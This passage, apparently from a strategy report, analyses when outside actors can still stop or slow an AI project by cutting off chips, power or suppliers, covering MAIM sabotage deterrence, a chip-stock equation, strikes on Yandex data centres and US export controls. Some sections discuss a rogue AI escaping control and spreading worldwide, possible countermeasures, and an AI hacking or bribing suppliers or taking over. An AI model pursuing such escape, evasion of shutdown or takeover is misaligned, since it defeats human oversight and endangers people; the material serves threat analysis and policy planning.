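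Powerful states would also have the means to shut a project down, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for developers to bury them easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In this report's terms, they claim that no AI project has crossed the defensibility threshold against a great power.

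Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible responses as a ladder of escalation. A worried state begins with espionage, to find out how far its rival has got. It can then try covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil the rival's work. The next step is an open cyberattack on the data centres or their power supply, followed by physical strikes on the facilities. If those fail, the conflict may spread beyond AI. Making the ladder explicit is meant to let a rival see the later steps coming and stop before anyone takes them.

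The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM the sabotage comes first. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that retaliation would be unreliable and that states might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM depends on neither reliable retaliation nor identifying the attacker, since a project can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That answer works for covert sabotage but is less convincing for the ladder as a whole, because a warning is only useful if the target knows who sent it and what would make the attacks stop.

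### Objections to MAIM

Several critics doubt that states could detect a dangerous project in time to respond. Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can't observe AI development well and that a sudden jump in capability might surprise them. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues worry instead that a state might act on poor intelligence and attack too early. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections and other transparency measures they propose would help. They also note that in most projections a recursion takes months or years.

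The reply about races in general is fair, but it implies that MAIM would work badly until states accept inspections. The estimates of speed are also weaker than they sound, because researchers disagree widely about how much a fixed stock of chips would slow automated research. A state therefore could not safely assume that it had months.

Hardening and dispersal raise another difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if surveillance and better security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to be slow and expensive, so a state that tried it would fall behind in the race. They argue that a state that hardened its projects anyway while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then consider stronger measures. The UAE's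 interest in underground data centres slightly weakens this reply. Its officials have hinted at going underground because of Iranian drones, which has nothing to do with a bid for superintelligence, and a rival could easily misread a similar decision by a great power.

Better software may weaken the reply further. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs a giant campus today will need a ninth of the computation in two years. A project that aims only for a fixed level of capability could eventually fit in a bunker, though rivals with giant campuses would be further ahead by then. MAIM therefore looks strongest while the most dangerous systems still need the largest facilities.

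Critics also fear that the threats would cause the conflict they are supposed to prevent. Rehman and colleagues call threatened sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. In a crisis, each side could believe that it was the one defending itself. Rehman and colleagues, and separately Abecassis, also argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

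Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race regardless, but they argue the threat would still be useful. The racing state would have to spend money on defences, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals tied the worst threats to a recursion. They do not think a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response. Their reply is strongest when stopping means giving up only the most dangerous kind of research. If rivals demanded an end to the whole programme, Rehman's point would still hold.

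Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims that lead to two conclusions, and reviews the grounds for them. Wildeford and Delaney question whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could quickly widen such a gap. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments have the foresight to act in time. The reply to this seems strong, because intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, as with the hackers in the Massachusetts utility.

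The last major dispute is about red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Critics say that MAIM has none clear enough to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that disruption is justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing its successors without human help. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

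A recursion may be nearly as hard to identify if, as Cotra expects, AI systems take over the work gradually. A government could keep a few human researchers on site and deny that it had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja would settle such cases through continuing talks and, if necessary, early and limited acts of sabotage meant as a message. That could work between governments that talk often, but between those that don't, the sabotage may come before any other communication.

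In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however the technology develops. Their plan does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it. But it is in tension with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A country can't easily make its projects safe from sabotage while reassuring rivals that they could still stop those projects.

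### A rogue AI with no single location

MAIM assumes that a state knows which buildings to threaten. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a harder case, in which an AI has escaped human control, has spread or is about to spread around the world, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. Vermeer also supposes that the AI might be able to function without human maintainers, which would put it past the survival threshold.

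He examines three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global effect. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them. It would also cripple infrastructure that people need, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for the start of a war. Another is to shut down the internet, which would hinder the AI's spread and coordination but also disrupt essential services. The shutdown would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many redundant parts. A third is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing resources. This is more targeted but still speculative, and people might lose control of these programs as well.

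Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop such an AI reliably. Governments should therefore plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient. Above all, they should prevent the situation from arising.

His pessimism applies only to an AI that has already spread. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. He also leaves out strikes on power and computing facilities because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. These measures could be decisive against an AI confined to a few known sites. An AI that had spread but still depended on human technicians would be less vulnerable, but the technicians could still stop maintaining its machines once they knew which ones it was using.

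Governments would first have to work out what was happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US national security officials. In one scenario, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack, and participants found they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. A rogue AI mistaken for a foreign government's hackers might gain time, and might even provoke a conflict between the states that needed to cooperate against it.

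### Industry as military strength

A project could defend itself much better if it had its own factories. War planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to arms, and Binder argues that industrial capacity and military power are still linked. An automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones. It would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers. A country with a small population could then field more firepower than a much larger one that had not automated.

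Such factories could supply a project under attack with the interceptors and spare parts that others now import. They could also replace data centres faster. The project might eventually protect itself without a state's help, and even the host state's army would have reason to hesitate before moving against it.

This would take years. Binder says that a two-year head start gives four times the production, which is true once output doubles every year, but growth is slower in the early stages. While electricity generation still takes four years to double, a two-year lead gives only about 40 per cent more electricity. A single company with $1 trillion of capital, or about 3 per cent of the American total, would need five doublings to match the United States, even if American capital did not grow.

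Greater production would not make a project safe straight away, either. A rival's existing missiles can destroy a factory before it has made anything, and no quantity of drones or artillery shells protects a country from nuclear weapons. The build-up would also be hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The obvious time to attack would be while the automated arms industry was visibly growing but could not yet defend itself, so the project would need a powerful protector during those years.

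## How can a cutoff fail at one threshold and bind at another?

Wear, attacks and the loss of suppliers all reduce the number of machines a project has working, so one equation can cover them. Let K be the stock of working chips and p the number of chips the project makes for itself each year. Wear removes chips at a rate d and attacks remove them at a rate a. After a cutoff nothing arrives from outside, so

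yearly change in K = p − (d + a) × K

The stock stops changing when production matches losses, at K* = p/(d + a). It moves towards that level from wherever it starts:

K(t) = K* + (K0 − K*) × e^(−(d + a)t)

With no production and no attacks, this is the equation behind the runway formula. The invented project here is larger than the earlier one. It has one million chips on the day of the cutoff, needs at least 100,000, and loses 10 per cent a year to wear. For this project, the argument for separating the thresholds has five steps:

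1. A cutoff ends deliveries but leaves the project its installed chips and whatever it can make unaided.
2. The project survives if it can replace the wear on its minimum stock, which takes 10,000 chips a year.
3. It expands only if it can more than replace the wear on its whole stock, which takes over 100,000 chips a year at the start.
4. Attacks add to the losses, so a project that survives or expands in peacetime may still collapse in a war.
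5. A cutoff can therefore fail to stop a project and yet end its growth, or decide whether it outlasts an attack.

### Survival and growth without attacks

A cutoff leaves the project's own production intact only if that production needs nothing from outside. If a factory makes 60,000 chips a year with imported chemicals, p falls to zero when the chemicals run out. A project that rents its chips may lose K as well. Some inputs are easy to overlook because nobody sells them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that feedback loops are common, as when data from users improves the model they use. A project that lost its customers would lose that data too. The figures below therefore count only chips that the project can make without outside help.

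Suppose the project makes 5,000 chips a year. Production would balance wear only once the stock fell to 50,000 chips, which is below the minimum, so the project would eventually fail. But that would take about 29 years, compared with 23 if it made no chips. After ten years it would still have 400,000 chips, four times what it needs, and might look healthy.

At 60,000 chips a year, the stock shrinks until it settles at 600,000. The project loses 40 per cent of its chips but stays well above its minimum, so it survives the cutoff. Wear would have to rise from 10 to 60 per cent a year before the stock settled at the minimum. But the cutoff does end the project's growth. If outsiders had kept supplying another 140,000 chips a year, the stock would have grown towards two million.

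A project that makes 200,000 chips a year can grow its stock towards two million by itself, reaching 1.6 million after ten years. But it has not fully crossed the growth threshold, because the number of chips that wear out each year rises with the stock until it equals the 200,000 produced. To keep growing, the project also has to expand its factories. If production stayed at 20 per cent of the stock each year, the stock would grow at 10 per cent a year, doubling about every seven years, until some other input ran short.

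| Own production a year | Where the stock settles | Result without attacks | Highest attack rate it could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Below the minimum after 23 years | None |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | Below the minimum after 29 years | None |
| 60,000 | 600,000 | Survives but shrinks | 0.5 a year |
| 200,000 | 2,000,000 | Grows, then levels off | 1.9 a year |

A cutoff thus stops this project's growth without ending its operation if the project itself makes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year. The range is wide because the project starts with ten times as many chips as it needs. A project that started close to its minimum would have almost no such range, and a cutoff that stopped its growth would soon threaten its survival too.

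### Adding attacks

Suppose an enemy destroys chips at a continuous proportional rate of 2 a year, enough to eliminate half of any batch in about four months and 86 per cent within a year. The project that makes 200,000 chips a year would fall below its minimum after two and a half years and eventually settle near 95,000 chips. If the attacks stopped after six months, it would still have about 412,000 chips, but it would need more than four and a half years to get back to a million.

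Under this attack, a cutoff becomes decisive again. To hold its minimum of 100,000 chips, the project has to replace 210,000 a year, but it makes only 200,000. Outsiders could save it by delivering the other 10,000, which it could have done without indefinitely in peacetime. The example is deliberately close, since an attack rate of 1.9 would have left the project exactly at the minimum, but the effect is general. Attacks raise the amount a project needs to produce, so they can make it depend on suppliers it had outgrown.

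Russia's experience in October 2026 is the closest real example. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of Yandex (Russia's counterpart to Google), one of the social network VK, and one that the bank Sberbank was still building, according to Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American A100 chips, and Mint's *Decoded* (2026) says Russia has had trouble getting advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Security researcher Oleg Shakirov says Russia must import most of the replacement equipment, which sanctions and high world demand make difficult (quoted from Politico in the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*).

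Restrictions on chips had not shut Yandex down in more than four years, but they matter much more once it has to replace destroyed machines. The company kept most of its business running. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report, says Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other Russian data centres. It also says experts expect the rebuilding to take months or even years and AI research to suffer. That fits the difference between survival and growth, though nobody outside Yandex knew how many servers it had lost.

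### Why the order is not fixed

A project that can keep adding chips can also maintain the minimum number it needs, so a project that meets the growth threshold for hardware normally meets the survival threshold too. With software, a project can grow for a while without meeting the survival threshold, because it can improve its models on chips that it cannot replace. It can reach the defence threshold before or after the other two.

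The project that makes 60,000 chips a year survives without growing. A cutoff by its suppliers would keep it from expanding but would not shut it down. The same is true of the imaginary project with a dam.

A country or project can also grow quickly and remain easy to attack. In the LessWrong comments on the Forethought post about outgrowing the world, one reader argues that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a lead of months or years in AI-run research. His argument assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong blockade. His example is Israel reaching superintelligence six months before the United States. He imagines it spending its income from software, drugs and films on rare minerals while it converts factories to make advanced robots, and he thinks it would start covering its desert with fusion reactors and mines within months.

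The commenter admits this scenario is unlikely, because the United States has far more computing power and would probably catch up fast. Even if everything else worked, the country in the scenario would need imported minerals for its first robots, so a blockade would hurt most at the start. He is not sure a blockade would succeed, since that depends on how much industry and raw material the first robots require. An air strike would not depend on those requirements, and could destroy the country's factories within a week even after it had passed the growth threshold.

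American data centres are already in the opposite position. A nuclear-armed state protects them, but they run on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Foreign suppliers could halt their expansion, even though an air force is unlikely to bomb them.

Ukraine shows that dependence can even improve defence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud, so operators can move a service to another country when a Russian strike hits its data centre. Russia relies more on domestic services, and a former head of Yandex in Ukraine told the Kyiv Independent that about 80 per cent of Russian data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. A representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange said Russia would have to strike a hundred sites continuously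 to knock out Ukraine's internet access.

The comparison has limits. An online shop needs far less hardware than a frontier AI system, so it can move much more easily. Ukraine's arrangement also gives Amazon power over it that no foreign company has over Yandex. If Amazon refused to serve Ukraine, Ukraine would lose much of that resilience. A project in the same position would be hard to bomb, but its foreign provider could easily cut it off.

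### How the thresholds affect one another

Expansion gives a project more to defend. The equation assumes that an attacker destroys a constant share of the stock, so a project with twice as many chips loses twice as many. That is reasonable for a software flaw that affects every site, but an attacker with a limited supply of missiles may be able to destroy only a fixed number. Suppose the limit is 150,000 chips a year. The project that makes 200,000 a year would settle at a stock of 500,000, while the one that makes 60,000 would fall below its minimum in a little over six years. Expansion therefore helps a project withstand such an attacker, unless it frightens rivals into building more missiles.

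Defence also uses output that could have gone to expansion. In Binder's estimate, an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months instead of about every 12. Over five years it would grow eightfold instead of 32-fold, so a project that put the other half into defence would end up with a quarter of the industry it could have had. The project could instead build its defences later, from a much larger base, but only if nobody attacked in the meantime.

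The trade-off may be milder in the early years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain at first, because the industries that make machines and structures cannot expand faster. With half-year construction delays, electricity output first doubles after 4.3 years if the economy reinvests half its output, and after 4.1 years if it reinvests 70 per cent or more. But the model assumes that the rest is spent on today's mix of consumer goods. Interceptors and radar need some of the same machinery and metals as new factories, so defence would probably slow growth more than these figures suggest.

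Growth and defence also call for different buildings. In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's newsletter, Binder discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. When capital doubles every year, money spent on a durable building could instead have gone into equipment that would have multiplied 32-fold in five years. Such an economy would therefore avoid building bunkers. Many cheap, scattered sites would serve both growth and defence better, provided the project could connect and power them.

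A project that only survives falls behind rivals that grow. If a rival also begins with a million chips and doubles its stock every year, it will have 32 million after five years, while the project that makes 60,000 a year will have about 843,000. The surviving project's software may be much better than it was at the cutoff, but the rival will have improved its software too.

This eventually weakens the survivor's defences, because the defensibility threshold depends on what the attacker can do. The commenter under Forethought's post calculates that if technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would amount to 50 years of ordinary military progress. He thinks that over the past century, a lead of 20 or perhaps 40 years would have let a small country beat a large one. He doesn't count the time an army needs to build weapons once they are designed. Even so, a slower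 rival's defences could be adequate at the time of the cutoff and later become useless.

Whether a project can make up lost ground depends on how growth works. Davidson's Forethought post considers a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. But Davidson expects growth to accelerate as automated economies get larger, and he illustrates this with

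Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y is output, Y0 is its starting level and k is a constant. In this formula the growth rate equals k × Y, so an economy that shrinks to a third of its size also grows only a third as fast. Davidson's example leaves relative positions unchanged because every country takes the same hit. A cutoff aimed at one project would leave its rivals larger and faster-growing, and the gap would widen even if the project had every industry it needed. That makes a temporary cutoff more useful to rivals than the simpler model suggests, although nobody has observed an economy growing in this way.

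### Objections to separating them

A very capable AI might cross all three thresholds at almost the same time. The commenter under the Forethought post put the chance that superintelligent systems could design and build nanobots, or something similar, in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. The systems would work out the theory first, then run only the experiments they needed, perhaps in thousands of laboratories around the world. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent. If such machines could copy themselves from common materials, they might replace power plants, chip factories and armies at the same time. There would then be no period in which the AI could survive without its suppliers but still needed them to grow.

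Even in this scenario the AI begins by buying access to other people's laboratories, so it depends on outsiders until the machines work. Davidson suggested that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could refuse to deal with the leading AI company, wait six months and sell to a competitor. The commenter replied that the AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff, or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines. All of these except hacking also require willing sellers or workers, and a broad enough cutoff could try to exclude them. The thresholds therefore still describe what the AI lacks beforehand, but the objection does mean that governments shouldn't plan on having time between one threshold and the next.

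Cotra's stages in Planned Obsolescence imply at least some gap between survival and defence. She expects AI systems that reach supremacy in production to be supreme in practically any physical contest too, and thinks they could then trivially take over the world if they wanted to. But she places this stage well past the point at which an AI population is barely self-sufficient.

The thresholds may also be too gradual for anyone to say when a project has crossed them. In the worked case, a project that makes 10,000 chips a year survives forever, while one that makes 9,500 takes 52 years to fall below its minimum, which is longer than any supplier would wait. Near the survival threshold, it is therefore more useful to ask how many years a project has left. Growth is easier to judge, because both projects begin to shrink as soon as deliveries stop.

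Gradual progress can still end in an abrupt change. In the farming example from Planned Obsolescence, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but the machines produce nothing without people. A project could automate nearly all its work over many years and still produce nothing once its last few workers left. The share of a project's work that machines do is a poor measure of whether it could survive without people.

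Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a related doubt about smooth growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, where they argue that weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else, restrain explosive growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's model puts output only about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. They label their draft very preliminary and warn that its numbers will change. But a project under a cutoff would have more weak links than the trading economy they describe.

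The chip equation includes such links only implicitly, through p. Suppose the factory that makes 200,000 chips a year needs an imported coating and has a two-year stock of it. The number of chips rises to 1.18 million before the coating runs out and production stops. The chips then wear out until only the minimum number is left, about 27 years after the cutoff. One missing input ends growth after two years and survival after 27, which is a strong reason to treat the two thresholds separately. If the missing input were instead a part for the only power plant, everything would stop at the same time.

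A concentrated strike is just as hard to describe with an average rate. The Yandex site at Sasovo held tens of thousands of servers and two of the company's three supercomputers, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). If a single strike destroyed two thirds of the invented project's chips but spared its factory, the project would be back to a million chips in about five years. If the strike also destroyed the factory and the project could not rebuild it, the remaining chips would last 12 years. If the strike hit the power supply instead, the project might stop that night with most of its chips undamaged. Passing the equation's test is therefore necessary for a project to last but not sufficient, because the project may still depend on a single building.

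## What can outside actors still achieve at each stage?

Some outsiders who put pressure on an AI project may want to stop it, and others only to slow its growth. A government might threaten a cutoff to get a concession, such as access for inspectors. It might want to delay one dangerous step until the government has signed a treaty or built its own defences. Or it might let the project grow freely as long as the project does not outgrow everyone else combined.

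The table shows which tools would still serve each aim. It assumes the outsiders include a state with strong armed forces. The last column describes a project that can withstand them.

| Aim | No threshold crossed | Survival only | Survival and growth | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the project | Cutoff, once stocks run out | Only force | Only force | Neither |
| Slow it | Cutoff | Cutoff | Mainly force | Force, to a degree |
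| Win concessions | Threat of a cutoff | Threat of a cutoff, if the project wants to grow | Threat of force | Neither, so outsiders must offer something |
| Gain time | Cutoff | Cutoff, if the dangerous step needs more hardware | Mainly force | Little from either |
| Keep it from outgrowing everyone | Cutoff | Cutoff, for as long as it lasts | Only force, unless rivals grow faster | Neither, unless rivals grow faster |

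The survival threshold matters most to outsiders who want to stop the project. For outsiders with other aims, cutting off supplies keeps much of its effect until the project can also grow unaided. But threatening to withhold new chips gives them little leverage over a project that does not aim to grow. Even after a project passes all three thresholds, strikes might still slow it down, because the defensibility threshold only requires it to keep operating.

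The table leaves out projects, such as American data centres, that are well defended but still depend on suppliers. Every cutoff in the first column would work against them, but force probably would not.

### What each outsider controls

Among suppliers, cloud companies can act fastest, because a project that rents computing loses it as soon as the provider closes the account. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If a chip maker refuses to sell to the project, the full effect takes years, because the project keeps the chips it has already installed.

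A supplier that refuses to sell gives up income, but the loss is small if other customers are waiting. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips in China, the market it had designed them for. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before. Its revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1 per cent, to $33.8 billion, and was still 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. A firm that sells mainly to one AI project would suffer far more, and would have to worry that a competitor would take the order.

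In the discussion under his post on outgrowing the world, Davidson argued that a monopolist like ASML could hold out well against a leading AI company. ASML keeps its secrets on machines with no internet connection and in its employees' heads, so he doubts that hackers could get them. Copying its factories would take many months, because ASML built them with years of its suppliers' output. It might demand a large share of the AI company's profits instead of refusing to sell. If many suppliers did the same, the AI company could grow quickly and still not outgrow the rest of the world.

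A utility can almost immediately stop a project that has no power supply of its own, but it would lose a big customer. At an assumed price of $50 a megawatt-hour, a campus that draws 750 megawatts pays about $330 million a year. Developers are also building private power plants because a grid connection can take years. Brookings points out that these plants still compete for scarce gas and turbines. A private gas plant therefore takes leverage away from the utility and gives some of it to the pipeline company and the turbine maker.

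A host government can use the tools of utilities and cloud companies as well as its own, because it can give them orders. Brookings notes that governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, which block growth but don't affect existing sites. Some governors are turning to taxes on the energy that data centres use. Brookings also worries that a foreign host could use its hold over American data centres in a diplomatic dispute, because moving them would be so expensive.

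Using this power becomes more disruptive once the government relies on the project. Hospitals, banks and ministries that run on its models would stop working if the project stopped. Davidson expects a company with a monopoly on frontier AI to try to make the government over-reliant on its services, and to warn officials that interference would damage the economy. A government could reduce the disruption by letting the company keep serving its users while banning new training runs and new sites. This would slow the project without stopping it, but inspectors would need to be able to tell whether chips were being used for training or for serving users.

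A rival state usually has no authority over the site. It can restrict exports, persuade allies to do the same, or resort to sabotage, on which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies. Export restrictions work slowly and invite retaliation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which suggests China would lose more if both sides stopped trading chips. But China could stop selling magnets, as it did in 2025. A project with customers in the rival state could also retaliate by cutting off their access to its models.

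### Davidson on trade and decoupling

In his Forethought post, Davidson asks whether a country with a lead in AI could deliberately cut itself off and then outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If growth speeds up as economies get larger, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and pull ahead of it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output before cutting itself off. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly raise the United States' share that high, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

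He then considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more chips. The gains from trade are therefore very large, and he thinks a sudden break is unlikely. Even if a break cut every country's output to a third, as in his example, a leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest.

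In his growth formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and starts by growing at 60 per cent a year, while the rest of the world starts at 40 per cent. If the break caused no loss of output, the leader's share would reach 86 per cent after a year and a half. If both sides first lost two thirds of their output, reaching that share would take four and a half years. In this model, the break gains the outsiders three years but doesn't change who wins.

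Davidson finds gradual decoupling especially plausible. The leader would replace its foreign suppliers over time, so its output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly than if the leader kept trading. Threatening to stop trade gives outside actors little leverage over a country that is already preparing to do without it.

A country's bargaining power depends on how well it would do without a deal. A leader able to bear the losses from having no deal would recover after a while, whereas the others would fall further and further behind. They might therefore accept terms that spare everyone those losses but still let the leader outgrow them.

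The argument depends heavily on Davidson's assumption that everyone's output falls by the same proportion. He uses the threefold loss as an illustration, not an estimate. If the leader's output fell to a fifth while everyone else's fell to a third, the leader in the example would drop from 60 per cent of world output to 47 per cent, and the others would outgrow it. An embargo on inputs that only outsiders can make might have that effect. The argument also doesn't apply to a single AI company below the survival threshold, which would have no tolerable alternative to a deal.

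Davidson is most uncertain about copying. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can learn from its products and publications, and by spying on it. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, because the leader's own companies would want to sell abroad and use foreign workers and factories. Outsiders who mainly want to avoid being outgrown may therefore do better by trading and copying than by imposing an embargo, which would cut them off from the technology.

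Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter who thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo, links to an earlier post of his own. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputed the view that trade and theft would keep every AI project close to its competitors. He later added a note that the post's original argument contained a big mistake, so the newer comment has to be judged on its own reasoning.

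Kokotajlo argued that people copy at human speed. If a country's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers still need months to take a new product apart, and by then it is obsolete. Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would have AI too. Kokotajlo thought that AI six months behind the leader's would be too slow. Davidson agreed that this was plausible, but he expects software progress to level off eventually. Other countries would then get equally good AI, and they could catch up if building the new industry still took years. Kokotajlo expects the leader to own more than half of the useful industry by that time.

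Being outgrown may be less dangerous for countries with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that his post had overlooked this.

### US chip controls on China

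Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This partial cutoff limits what China can add but does not switch off the chips it already has.

China's stock of AI chips is still growing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total of about 2 million. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That alone would increase China's stock by more than 40 per cent. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, more than eleven times China's total at the start of 2026.

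Other estimates are similar. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), deliberately assumes very high Huawei production and still puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026. CFR and Feith both favour strict controls, but Epoch AI's figure of less than 4 per cent is close to theirs.

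If a country cannot keep up with this expansion, its share of the world's AI computing power falls quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the world's total stock grew at that rate, the share of a country that added nothing would fall by 60 per cent in one year and by about 94 per cent in three, even if all its chips kept running. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had been falling.

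The controls probably don't explain all of this decline. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they might have bought far fewer chips than American companies even in an open market. The controls also leave gaps besides smuggling. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent computing power in other countries, subject to some screening.

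The effect of the controls is clearer in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, and another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that is easier to get. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

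The effect on Chinese models has been much weaker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, even though the United States had far more computing power. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) attributes the narrowing gap to efficiency gains, open-source work and large-scale deployment. It describes the recent loosening of US controls as a sign that containment has been costly and may have sped up Chinese innovation.

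Production figures contradict a Huawei executive's stronger claim that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the controls. Rosa & Roubini's claim about innovation is harder to judge, because nobody knows how Chinese researchers would have done with unlimited chips. But a shortage gives them a strong reason to look for efficient methods, which would remain useful if the controls ended. The controls seem to have slowed the growth of China's hardware considerably, but they have not come close to stopping its AI projects.

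### The timing problem

Outsiders have the most leverage over a project when it is young. It owns few spare parts, rents most of its computing and has no factories, and few people would miss its services. But at that stage it has probably done nothing to justify a cutoff, and its suppliers are making money from it. By the time the danger is obvious, the project may have years of stockpiled supplies and users across the country who depend on it. If closing it would cost the host country 1 per cent of national output today, and that dependence doubled every year, the cost would be 16 per cent after four years.

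Threats of a cutoff make this worse because they give the project a reason to prepare. If it starts buying a part at twice the rate it uses it, each day of warning adds a day's supply to its stock. At that rate, a year of public debate about a cutoff would give it a year's supply of anything it could still buy. It would begin with cheap parts, such as filters and pumps, because running out of those would otherwise have stopped it first.

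In 2024 and 2025, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large numbers of foreign memory and logic wafers, the silicon discs that hold finished chips. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei will use up the last of them in 2026. The stockpile softened the effect of export controls for about two years, but a growing company uses up its reserves quickly.

A cutoff also encourages the target to make the missing input itself. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Withholding memory would then give outside actors less leverage, and Huawei would be held back more by its lack of the best chip-making machines.

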